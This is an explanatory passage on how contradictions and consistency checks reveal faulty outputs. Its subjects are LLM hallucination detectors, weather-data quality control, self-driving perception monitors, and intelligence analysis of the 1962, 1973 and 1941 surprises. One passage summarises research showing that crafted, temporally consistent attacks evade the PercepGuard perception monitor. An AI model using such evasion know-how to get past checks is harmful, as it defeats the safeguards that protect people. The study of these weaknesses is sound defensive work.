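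Once a check has found a contradiction, somebody has to decide how to resolve it. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts can't both be right, since anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this makes both forecasts more accurate. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast, which was exactly right, less accurate.

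Yuan and colleagues asked a language model with no special training to reconcile GPT-5.1's forecasts. It removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set also removed every contradiction, and it improved the score by 2.8%. Their own method, a model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the numbers, improved the score by 9.3% and reduced the contradictions by 82% to 90%. When they withheld the reasoning, the improvement fell to 2.7%. Most of the gain came from evidence about which forecast to trust, and the contradiction alone could not provide that evidence.

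### Asking the same question many times

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used this variation to detect invented facts. A model that has seen a lot of text about Lionel Messi will describe him as a footballer nearly every time. If it is asked about a John Smith it has no information on, the profession it gives is likely to change from one answer to the next.

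SelfCheckGPT used GPT-3 to write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human annotators checked the 1,908 sentences and found something false in about 73% of them. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more versions of each passage. Another model judged whether each version supported each sentence in the original passage, and a sentence's score was the share of versions that did not support it.

The researchers measured the result by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that are false as the detector works down its ranked list. The method scored 93.4, but flagging sentences at random would have scored 73.0 because most of them were false. On the harder task of finding the worst sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, the method scored 53.2, against 29.7 for chance. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the idea to individual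 facts, because a single sentence can contain both true and false ones.

Answers can also differ in wording while meaning the same thing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore compare meanings. They draw ten answers to a question and group two answers together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. They then calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. In the simplest version, ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, a split of seven to three gives 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

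A common score for such detectors is the AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning.

Later tests gave weaker results. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.595 and versions of SelfCheckGPT 0.579, while a detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other signals reached 0.825. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that a detector's performance depends on the task and the model. A published score may therefore not carry over, so anyone using one of these checks should measure it on their own task.

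### Twenty answers to one military crisis

The same approach can test advice. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five models recommend a course of action to the American president in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt and measured how far apart every pair was in meaning.

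A score of 0 means that two answers are identical, and a score near 1 means that they are unrelated. To interpret the scores in between, the researchers deliberately altered some other texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They set 0.25 as the threshold for a real difference, and by that standard no model gave a consistent pair of answers.

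Two of GPT-4's answers scored 0.73. Both proposed talks through the United Nations. But one also advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now, while the other advised spending $200 million on automated defences and letting crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese maritime militia.

Reducing the randomness setting from 1.0 to 0.2 made the answers more alike, but the differences were still larger than rewording would explain. The researchers then turned the randomness off and rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning. For most models, the answers varied about as much as they had at a setting of 0.2.

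These differences are weaker evidence of error than a forecast of 60% and 60%. Two different recommendations can both be sensible, and a vague prompt allows many. The answers became more alike when the researchers added a specific incident to respond to. But an officer who asks once sees only one of the 20 answers and can't tell how much the others would have differed.

### Mistakes that repeat

Repeated sampling catches only mistakes that vary from sample to sample. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data. *HACK* (2025) reports that models also sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the correct information.

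Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors where the samples differed in meaning.

Much of that drop follows from the definition. If all the answers agree, the entropy is at or near zero, just as it is for a perfectly reliable answer. More worryingly, the errors that varied became much rarer in larger models, but the self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated sampling will therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

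Invented facts can also support one another within a single answer, because once a model has written something false, it continues as if the claim were true. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied long answers in which one false claim came directly after another. There were nearly four times as many follow-on claims as claims that started a run, but semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the follow-on claims.

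Asking a different model may help catch errors that a model makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Comparing models' answers can miss errors that the models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared, confident errors between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though on only 46 questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right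 on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer.

The 9.6% and the 87% measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those where Llama answered correctly. The legal test counted only the models that failed, and those models had only a few wrong options to choose from.

Someone deciding whether to believe an output needs to know how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose the second model agrees with 90% of the first one's right answers. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about nine if it repeats 9.6% of the wrong answers, but by only 1.5 if it repeats 60% of them.

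### Objects that move in the wrong way

A car's cameras and laser scanners detect the same objects many times a second, which gives many outputs to compare. In the simple case of the traffic light on the motorway, if the display shows the light staying 30 metres ahead while the car travels at 100 km/h, the outputs conflict because traffic lights are fixed to the ground. The label may still be right, because a lorry could be carrying traffic lights to a building site, in which case the mistake is to treat them as working signals. A traffic light standing beside a motorway would also be odd, but the outputs would not contradict one another, and judging how odd it is takes knowledge of roads.

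*AD²* (2026) proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between cameras with overlapping fields of view and between successive moments from the same camera. An altered image may cause an error in one camera's output for an instant, but the error is harder to sustain across several cameras and over time.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes PercepGuard, a check by Man and colleagues that compares an object's label with how the object moves. Perception software labels each object and draws a box around it in every frame. PercepGuard gives the sequence of boxes to a separate classifier, which uses only the boxes to decide whether the object is, say, a car or a pedestrian. If the classifier's answer differs from the label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, an object labeled as a pedestrian is probably a car if its box changes shape and position like a car's.

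*FlyTrap* (2025) lists PercepGuard's published true-alarm rate as 99.0% and its false-alarm rate as 5.0%. An alarm is therefore strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds that a label is false by about 20. But false labels are rare on an ordinary drive. If the 5% applies to each object, a car that correctly labels 1,000 objects will get about 50 false alarms.

*Fight Fire with Fire* retested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which a detector had been made to mistake cars for pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score was 0.781, where F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Its originally published rates would give about 0.97 on an even mix of true and false labels.

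A similar check for laser scanners uses an object's motion to predict where it should appear next. Engineers use similar tests in physical systems, called residual tests, to compare each measurement with a prediction. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports a detection success rate of 98% and a recall of 91% for fake cars.

All these rates assume that nobody chose the errors to evade the check. *FlyTrap* reports that PercepGuard detected only 2.8% of errors that stayed consistent over time, which is lower than its false-alarm rate on ordinary objects. An operator facing an opponent who can produce such errors can therefore learn nothing from the absence of an alarm.

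### Consistent outputs can be absurd

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of nuclear war tomorrow and a 70% chance of no nuclear war is consistent. No trader could make a sure profit from these numbers, and recognizing that they are ridiculous would take some knowledge of the world. Fluri and colleagues warn that even a model that passes simple consistency checks does not deserve absolute trust.

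Oko's alerts in 1983 were also consistent with one another. They agreed on where the missiles came from, and one base can launch five missiles in succession. Petrov doubted the alerts because an attack with only five missiles seemed implausible to him, which he could not have concluded by comparing the alerts with one another.

The opposite mistake is to see a contradiction where there is none. The radar screens of 1983 would have been empty in the first minutes of a real attack too, so at that stage they did not contradict the satellite's report. To tell a contradiction from a delay, an operator has to know when a missile launched from Montana would first appear on the radar.

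## Checking an output against a model of the physical world

To know when a missile from Montana should first appear on a radar, an operator needs a world model, which is a set of equations, a simulator or a learned predictor that gives the expected observations. The operator can then test an output even when there are no others to compare it with. Weather forecasters do this on a large scale. In six weeks of late 2008, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) checked 5.4 million pressure readings from land stations alone.

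### How forecasters test a reading

A forecasting centre starts from an analysis, its best estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. It produces the analysis by correcting a forecast made a few hours earlier with new readings. A faulty reading could spoil the analysis, so the software first subtracts the forecast from each reading. Forecasters call the difference the innovation. *An adaptive buddy check for observational quality control* (Dee, Rukhovets and colleagues, 2000) explains that the name refers to the information in the reading that the forecast did not already contain.

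Readings and forecasts both contain errors, so some difference is normal. If the errors are independent, their variances add up:

expected spread = √(instrument error² + forecast error²)

Suppose the forecast pressure for a coastal town is 985 hectopascals (hPa), with a typical error of 2 hPa, and a barometer there with a typical error of 1 hPa reads 970. The innovation, which is the reading minus the forecast, is −15 hPa. Its expected spread is √5, or about 2.2 hPa, so the reading is 6.7 standard deviations from the forecast. A rule that rejects readings more than five standard deviations away, or about 11 hPa, would reject this one. If the errors followed a bell curve, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 50 billion readings.

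That figure depends on the forecast being as accurate as the forecasters assume. If the forecast has put a violent storm slightly in the wrong place, its typical error near the centre might be 8 hPa instead of 2. The spread would then be about 8.1 hPa and the reading 1.9 standard deviations from the forecast, which is not unusual.

Some centres use Bayes' rule for this check. The Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation's *Generic QC Filters* describes software that calculates the probability of a gross error, meaning a fault rather than ordinary imprecision. Suppose that one barometer reading in 100 is faulty, and that a faulty reading is equally likely to fall anywhere in a 60 hPa range. If the typical forecast error is 2 hPa, the probability that the reading of 970 is faulty is more than 99.9999%. If the typical forecast error is 8 hPa, the probability is about 2%, because the forecast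 is a worse guide to what the barometer should read.

### Giving doubtful readings less weight

Until 2009, ECMWF's software treated nearly all large outliers as gross errors that had nothing to do with the real weather. Tavolato and Isaksen (2014), in *On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, examined 18 months of innovations (the differences between observations and the model's forecast). They found that large innovations were much more common than a bell curve predicts, and that most of the readings behind them contained useful information.

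Some observations really were wrong. Between March and May 2007, Chinese aircraft reported above-freezing temperatures with a minus sign. In other cases, the model was wrong. Its terrain was too smooth to include Alpine valleys, so it put the ground above the stations there, and many of their barometers appeared to read 5 to 10 standard deviations too high.

In September 2009 ECMWF adopted a method based on the work of the statistician Peter Huber. The software looks for the analysis with the smallest total penalty for departing from the forecast and the readings. Let z be the gap between a reading and the analysis, divided by the reading's expected error. The usual penalty is z², which lets one wild reading pull the analysis a long way. Huber's penalty is also z² up to a chosen value c, but beyond that it grows in a straight line, as 2c|z| − c². A reading's weight is the ratio of the two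 penalties:

weight = (2c|z| − c²) / z²

With c set to 1, if a barometer with an error of 1 hPa gives a reading 15 hPa from the forecast, that reading starts with a weight of 13%. The table shows how the method changes the analysis in the invented example.

| Treatment of the reading of 970 hPa | Pressure in the analysis |
|---|---|
| Rejected | 985 hPa |
| Huber penalty | 981 hPa |
| Full weight | 973 hPa |
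| Huber penalty, three barometers in the town all reading 970 | 973 hPa |
| Huber penalty, four barometers in the town all reading 970 | 971 hPa |

A single barometer lowers the analysis by only 4 hPa here, and a reading of 900 hPa would lower it no further. But several barometers that agree can outweigh the forecast. *Huber norm quality control in the IFS* (Tavolato and Isaksen, 2010) explains that the weights of such readings rise as the analysis moves towards them.

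ECMWF raised the limit for outright rejection from about 5 standard deviations to about 15 because a single bad reading could now do less damage. The software then discarded 0.19% of land pressure readings at this stage, down from 0.58%. In ECMWF's current *IFS Documentation*, the software flags a surface-station reading at 3 standard deviations but rejects it only at 18. A limit is still useful for removing absurd readings, such as a temperature of absolute zero.

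Some rules also account for what errors tend to look like. According to another part of ECMWF's *IFS Documentation*, the software rejects an aircraft's report of zero wind if the forecast wind is above 5 metres per second. This is much stricter than the general rule for wind, presumably because missing or failed measurements often look like zeros.

### The storms of December 1999

Two violent storms hit Europe on 26 and 27 December 1999. Stations in France and Germany measured both storms well, but many weather services predicted them poorly. According to Dee and colleagues, the short-range forecast at Météo-France, the French weather service, had become very poor by the time the second storm reached the coast. A simple check against that forecast excluded many crucial readings. Their source is a personal communication, but later reconstructions support the account.

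ERA-Interim, ECMWF's later re-analysis of past weather, used the old checks. The software rejected most of the pressure readings near the centre of the second storm, including the lowest, 963.5 hPa. When meteorologists analysed the map by hand, they found that all the French readings were correct. The rejections left the storm too weak and too far east. When Tavolato and Isaksen repeated the analysis with Huber weights, every station kept a weight of at least 16%, and the centre of the storm moved west to the position indicated by the readings.

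Rejecting readings caused only part of the error. In the first storm, the lowest reading was 962.4 hPa, but the lowest pressure in ERA-Interim was 978.0 hPa. Huber weights lowered the ERA-Interim minimum only to 976.9 hPa, and a finer grid lowered it to 974.3 hPa. Most of the error remained, partly because the model could not represent such a small storm in enough detail.

Over three months of 2008, the change improved forecasts slightly on average in the northern hemisphere and not at all in the southern. The gains came mostly in unusual weather. In June 2008, for example, the old check had rejected balloon and aircraft readings over North America, most of them only just outside the limits. Using those readings greatly improved a five-day forecast for Europe that had been exceptionally poor.

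Dee and colleagues tried another remedy, a check that compares each suspicious reading with its neighbours and adjusts its tolerance to local conditions. If the trusted readings nearby differ from the forecast by twice as much as expected, the tolerance doubles. In their reconstruction of the second storm with NASA's system, a check with fixed tolerances gave a minimum pressure of 978.8 hPa. The adaptive check gave 973.6 hPa, closer to the 968.8 hPa average of the three lowest readings.

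The adaptive check correctly rejected a ship's report of 879.8 hPa, which may have been 979.8 with one digit wrong. But it also rejected a probably accurate report of 971.3 hPa from a station on the French coast. The same station reported 976.8 an hour later and 982.8 an hour after that, as expected if the storm was moving quickly inland. The software treated all readings within six hours as simultaneous, so the station's later reports seemed to contradict its first.

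### When a bad reading changes the forecast

More tolerant limits can also let in a persistent error. While testing the new method, Tavolato and Isaksen found an Antarctic station whose hourly pressure readings were about 18 hPa too low, very likely because the system had the wrong altitude for it. The software rejected nearly all of the readings at first, but when the gap between them and the model's values narrowed slightly, a few passed the relaxed check.

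Each reading had little weight, but they all contained the same error and there were no other stations nearby to outweigh them. The readings pulled the analysis down a little. The next forecast started from that analysis, so the next readings looked more plausible. Within a few cycles the forecast had moved about 8 hPa towards the faulty station. A separate program for correcting biased instruments then removed the remaining gap, which left the analysis about 9 hPa too low.

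The researchers noticed only because they had a second analysis to compare it with. They fixed the problem by letting the correction program handle larger errors, so it could remove almost all of the 18 hPa before the readings affected the forecast.

### The ozone hole

According to a popular story, NASA's computers threw away accurate satellite readings of very low ozone over Antarctica, and NASA discovered them only after British scientists announced the ozone hole in May 1985. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing this from colleagues who could not provide any facts, so he asked NASA and published the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

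Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, wrote that the software flagged measurements of total overhead ozone below 180 Dobson units as possible errors, rather than simply throwing them out. Nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983. McPeters blamed the myth that the software threw out the data on a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing and gave a wrong answer on a television programme.

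*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives a further reason for the flags. The software calculated total ozone using 21 standard atmospheric profiles ranging from 200 to 650 units, and it could not reliably process values far outside that range. Scientists at the time expected ozone to fall by only about 1% per decade, so they had no reason to include a profile for an ozone hole.

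The processing was running about nine months late, so the team reached the October 1983 data only in mid-1984. The number of flags suddenly rose, and the team began investigating within days. The usual first suspicion is a faulty sensor, according to RealClimate (2017), a blog by climate scientists. But the satellite's readings outside the polar region were normal, which would be odd if the instrument had failed.

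The team then compared the satellite data with readings from the South Pole, the only ground station in the area for which it had data. The station had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed fewer than 180. Those readings were wrong because the station's operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The station's readings from October 1984 agreed with the satellite data. That December, the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference, five months before the British paper appeared.

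These accounts come from NASA scientists with a reputation to defend, but a 1986 paper identified the South Pole readings as erroneous, which supports the central point. The software put the low values on hold and people investigated them, as they should have. The second source delayed the discovery most at that stage. The satellite's true readings looked absurd, but the second source's false reading of 300 units looked normal and would have passed a plausibility check.

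Earlier, in October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey wrote to a NASA centre about ozone readings of around 200 units at Halley Bay, a British station, and asked whether satellites could confirm them. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that the letter reached the ozone team, which worked at a different NASA centre. That team had not yet processed the satellite data.

### Errors that fit the equations

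An innovation is an example of a residual, the difference between a measurement and the value that a model gives for it. Engineers use residuals to check systems that have more sensors than they strictly need. They find the state of the system that best fits all the readings, calculate what each sensor should have read in that state, and raise an alarm if the differences are too large:

sum of (reading − fitted value)² / (expected error)² > threshold

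Suppose a person who weighs 70 kg steps on two bathroom scales, one of which reads 5 kg too heavy. The readings are 75 kg and 70 kg. The best fit is 72.5 kg, and each reading is 2.5 kg away from it. If the scales are normally accurate to 0.1 kg, something is clearly wrong, although the test cannot show which scale is at fault.

If both scales read 5 kg too heavy, they both show 75 kg for a 70 kg person. The best fit is 75 kg and the residuals are zero, as they would be for a person who weighed 75 kg. No residual test can detect an error that changes the readings in the same way as a real change in the system would, because the readings still satisfy the model's equations and the residuals stay the same. Adding more scales with the same fault would not help, but putting an accurate 20 kg weight on either scale would reveal the error.

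The Antarctic station became a case of this kind. Once the forecast and the correction program had incorporated the station's error, the innovations (the differences between the readings and the forecast) were close to zero, but the analysis was still wrong. A small residual shows that the readings and the model agree, which is evidence that they are right only if they would not both be wrong in the same way.

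### Video models and impossible events

Nobody has written equations for everything that might happen in front of a camera, as forecasters have for the atmosphere, so researchers train world models on video. One of them, Meta's V-JEPA 2, predicts a numerical summary of the missing or future parts of a video instead of the pixels. The difference between the predicted summary and the real one is the model's prediction error, which researchers often call its surprise.

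The method of testing these models comes from psychology. As *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains, psychologists time how long infants look at two events to learn which one violates the infants' expectations. To test an AI model, researchers show it two matching videos, one possible and one impossible, and count it as correct if its prediction error is higher for the impossible one. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

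*IntPhys 2* (2025) tests models on four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and do not pass through one another. Most of the models scored at about chance, while people were nearly perfect. But in the original *IntPhys* (2018), the 540 people recruited online made more errors when something hid the impossible event from view.

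Newer models have made some progress. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 57.8% on 2,048 pairs of videos from another benchmark, which is still close to guessing but 2.2 percentage points better than a comparable model trained without physical measurements over time.

Results are better in simple simulated worlds. *LeWorldModel* (2026) found that its model's prediction error rose when an object suddenly jumped to another place. A useful monitor should react much less to a harmless change of colour, and *Two Actions from One State* (2026) compared the two reactions. In one environment, a jump produced 7.5 times as much error as a colour change in the paper's own model, Fork-JEPA, but only 1.3 times as much in LeWorldModel. In the other two environments, the ratios were 3.4 and 3.0 for Fork-JEPA and 2.5 and 1.9 for LeWorldModel.

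A model can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. Researchers usually average the prediction error over the whole picture, so an unrelated difference in the background can decide the result. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured the error separately at the place and time of the violation. For one model early in training, the local and overall results disagreed on 28.7% of 150 pairs, but the model got fewer than half the pairs right by either measure. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, including pairs that both got wrong.

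### Why a surprise score makes a poor alarm

A monitor's task is harder than these tests. It gets one video, with no matching version for comparison, and must decide whether the prediction error is high enough to raise an alarm. A forecaster divides an innovation by its expected spread, but a raw surprise score isn't scaled this way, so a high score could mean that something impossible has happened or just that the scene is hard to predict.

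Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this directly with computer-generated videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each case the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping there is physically possible only if the platform is present, and falling further is possible only through the gap.

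On average, V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it, so the error tracked the ball's motion rather than whether that motion was physically possible. The researchers set an alarm threshold using 24 scenes and tested it on 256 others. The alarm was right 80.7% of the time for the gap but only 27.1% for the platform, an average of 53.9%.

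The threshold wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball came to rest on the platform. These figures imply that it also flagged about 77% of the impossible ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a video is impossible by only about 1.1. By comparison, PercepGuard's published alarm rates imply that an alarm multiplies the odds of a false label by about 20.

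Other tests by Hristov and colleagues suggest that the model contains more physical information than its prediction error shows. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations distinguished possible from impossible events in IntPhys 2 with 57.9% accuracy. But a smaller version of the model usually had a higher prediction error on a still video, made by repeating a single frame, than on the original moving scene. A parked car could therefore produce a higher error than a moving one, even though neither is impossible.

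These experiments use fairly simple scenes, and a better model or a score adjusted for scene type might do well. But a high score on matched pairs alone would not justify using a model as an alarm. Its developers would also need to measure how often it raises false alarms on ordinary video from the place where people will use it.

Even a perfect model of physics would miss some implausible situations, such as a working traffic light in the middle of a motorway. Some researchers look to language models for the knowledge of roads needed to catch these cases.

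### Screening missile tracks

Missiles are easier to model than everyday scenes because engineers know a lot about how they fly. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software is meant to reduce false tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi adds that AI could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment.

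Such checks might have helped in 1983, since a sunlit cloud does not climb and accelerate like a missile. But they would need measurements that the false signal had not already distorted. If software calculates speed and altitude by assuming that a bright spot is a missile, the same mistake that caused the false alarm may also make the results look reasonable.

Agahi also warns that detecting a launch is different from deciding whether it is a threat. For example, software that checked speed and altitude could have correctly accepted the track of the 1995 Norwegian research rocket, but whether the launch was an attack depended on who was responsible for it and why.

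## Asking whether the adversary would do it

An output is strategically plausible if the actors in the scenario it implies would have reason to do what it reports. Petrov relied on this test when he doubted that the Americans would start a war with five missiles. Intelligence services have used the same kind of argument for decades, and it led to some of their worst mistakes.

### The steps of the argument

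The person checking the output identifies the adversary, works out what it wants, and lists what else it could do. They then ask whether the reported act would serve those aims better than the alternatives. From the answer, they roughly estimate how often a real adversary would act this way, and compare that with how often a fault or a deception would produce the same report.

Every step before the last needs a premise about somebody else's mind. Suppose a government is considering a gamble that will gain it G if it succeeds and cost it L if a rival retaliates. If p is the probability of retaliation and V is the value of doing nothing, the gamble is worth taking when:

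(1 − p)G − pL > V

Suppose a government is considering a gamble in which it would lose four times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding. If doing nothing would leave it no better or worse off, the gamble makes sense only when the chance of failure is below 20%. An observer who puts that chance at 50% will call the gamble senseless, but the government acts on its own estimate and will go ahead if that estimate is 10%.

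V is also the government's own estimate. If it expects to lose twice as much by doing nothing as it hopes to gain by acting, it should act whenever p is below 60%. Even if the observer and the government agreed that the chance of retaliation was 50%, the government would then still have a good reason to act.

### Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962

On 19 September 1962, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (CIA, 1962), of why the Soviet Union was sending so many weapons there. They concluded that the main purpose was to protect Castro's government from the United States. The agencies saw that medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But they thought a submarine base was more likely, and judged either one "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October, an American spy plane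 photographed the missile sites.

Kent (1964), who headed the office responsible for the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*. He writes that the analysts had no direct evidence of missiles when they finished. Among more than a thousand reports from observers on the ground, the CIA's inspector general later found eight that could have referred to missiles. Kent thought at most two or three of them should have made analysts stop and think, and none had arrived in time. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved such observers wrong.

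Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from motives. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises. Americans were furious about a communist government in Cuba, and the analysts assumed that Moscow knew this. They thought it very unlikely that the Soviets would take such a risk, "and in Cuba of all places".

Kent says analysts making any such forecast assume that the foreign leader is in his right mind, has to discuss the decision with advisers, understands his country's traditional interests and is well informed. He thinks analysts can be fairly confident when all this holds, but no method will let them foresee a leader's dramatic mistake. He says the analysts missed the missiles "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

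His least convincing argument is that events partly vindicated the analysts because they, unlike Khrushchev, had predicted the American reaction correctly. But the estimate was supposed to predict what Khrushchev would do, which depended on the reaction he expected, and the analysts had used their own value of p in his calculation.

In *The Perils of Analysis*, a reply published by the CIA, Smith (2007) finds no sign that anyone tested the assumption that Moscow understood American anger. Khrushchev believed that the United States would not dare to act against the missiles in Cuba once they were operational, so he saw a way to avoid the danger that the analysts expected to deter him.

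The two also disagree about what Khrushchev was thinking. Kent speculates that the Soviets had concluded from American setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos that the United States had gone soft. Smith, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, writes that Khrushchev thought the United States was aggressive and was very worried about losing Cuba to an invasion. If so, V is an important part of the explanation, because doing nothing looked dangerous to him.

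One senior official, CIA director John McCone, did expect the missiles, and told a group of officials on 10 August that the Soviets would take the risk. There was also reason not to rely too much on the lack of photographs. According to *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, the top level of government realised that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, once operational, could hide further developments in Cuba.

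Kent is more persuasive when he argues against always assuming the worst. If analysts list every terrible thing an enemy could do, their readers will stop listening or panic. But analysts can call an act unlikely and still explain what would follow if they were wrong. Smith writes that since at least the mid-1990s, senior policymakers have increasingly required analysts to do both.

### Egypt and Syria, 1973

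Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 14:00 on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, put much of the blame for the failure to foresee the attack on a theory known in the intelligence branch as "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not start a war until it could strike deep into Israel from the air and paralyse the main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. The theory therefore implied that neither country would attack while Egypt lacked the aircraft for such strikes.

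This argument makes sense for a country that wants to defeat Israel on the battlefield. The Israelis had a reasonable picture of what Egypt could do, but they were wrong about what it would count as success. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, knew the odds were against him and planned a war that could succeed politically without a military victory.

The intelligence branch received numerous warnings in the days before the attack. The Agranat Commission found that the forces along the fronts were larger than ever, but the analysts explained them as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. After their confidence began to weaken on 5 October, they still rated the probability of war as "low" and even "lower than low". At about 4:30 the next morning, the director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, finally warned that war would begin that day at 18:00, which was four hours after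 it actually began.

The theory about air power was only one reason to think Egypt would wait. According to INSS's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*, Israeli leaders widely believed that the Soviet Union did not want a war and could restrain Egypt. At a General Staff meeting in April 1973, one participant said that if the Egyptians decided to fight, they would do so even if the Russians told them not to. Egypt had expelled its Soviet military advisers in July 1972.

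Some leaders had considered that Egypt might act against its apparent interests. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a meeting held ten months before the war. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, predicted there that Egypt would renew the fighting early in 1973, though only with local shooting along the Suez Canal. The account's heading includes the words "It Isn't Logical, It Shouldn't Happen, But It Might".

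The Egyptians had to interpret Israeli behaviour too. An intelligence report from just before the war, published by the Israel State Archives, describes their surprise that Israel was not responding to their preparations. They thought the Israelis either were confident and ready to destroy the Egyptian army or did not understand how serious the situation was. The second explanation was much closer to the truth.

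The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* objects that analysts always need a working assumption and have to choose between alternatives. That is fair, but the Agranat Commission also criticised what the assumption led people to do. Zeira did not use measures that might have revealed more about Egypt's plans. He had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves, so the army had no detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts without them. Both decisions made a mistaken forecast more harmful.

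### The radar contact at Pearl Harbor

An observer can also dismiss a true report without thinking about the enemy. On 7 December 1941, two American privates at the Opana radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft approaching from the north. *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*, from the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack, gives Elliott's recollection that the contact appeared at 7:02, about 136 miles away. The station's scheduled hours had ended at 7:00, and his partner at first saw no point in reporting it. Elliott persuaded him and telephoned the information centre.

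Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, the only officer there, thought for a moment and replied, "Well, don't worry about it." In the Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*, he said he thought the aircraft were friendly. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* states that he believed they were a scheduled flight of American B-17 bombers. Tyler testified that nobody had told him about the flight, but he suspected that bombers were coming because he had heard a radio station on his way to work.

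Nothing in his testimony suggests that he considered whether Japan would attack. He had a harmless explanation that seemed to fit, almost no training, and the impression that the whole operation was a practice run. He could have asked how many bombers were due and from which direction, but by his own account he contacted no one. The Japanese aircraft reached Pearl Harbor less than an hour after the first radar contact.

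More senior people did reason about Japan. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win, and earlier false alarms had made them less alert. In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for the CIA, Northridge examines how national stereotypes and wishful thinking affect such judgements. An argument that Japan could not win leaves out V, the value Japan's leaders put on staying at peace.

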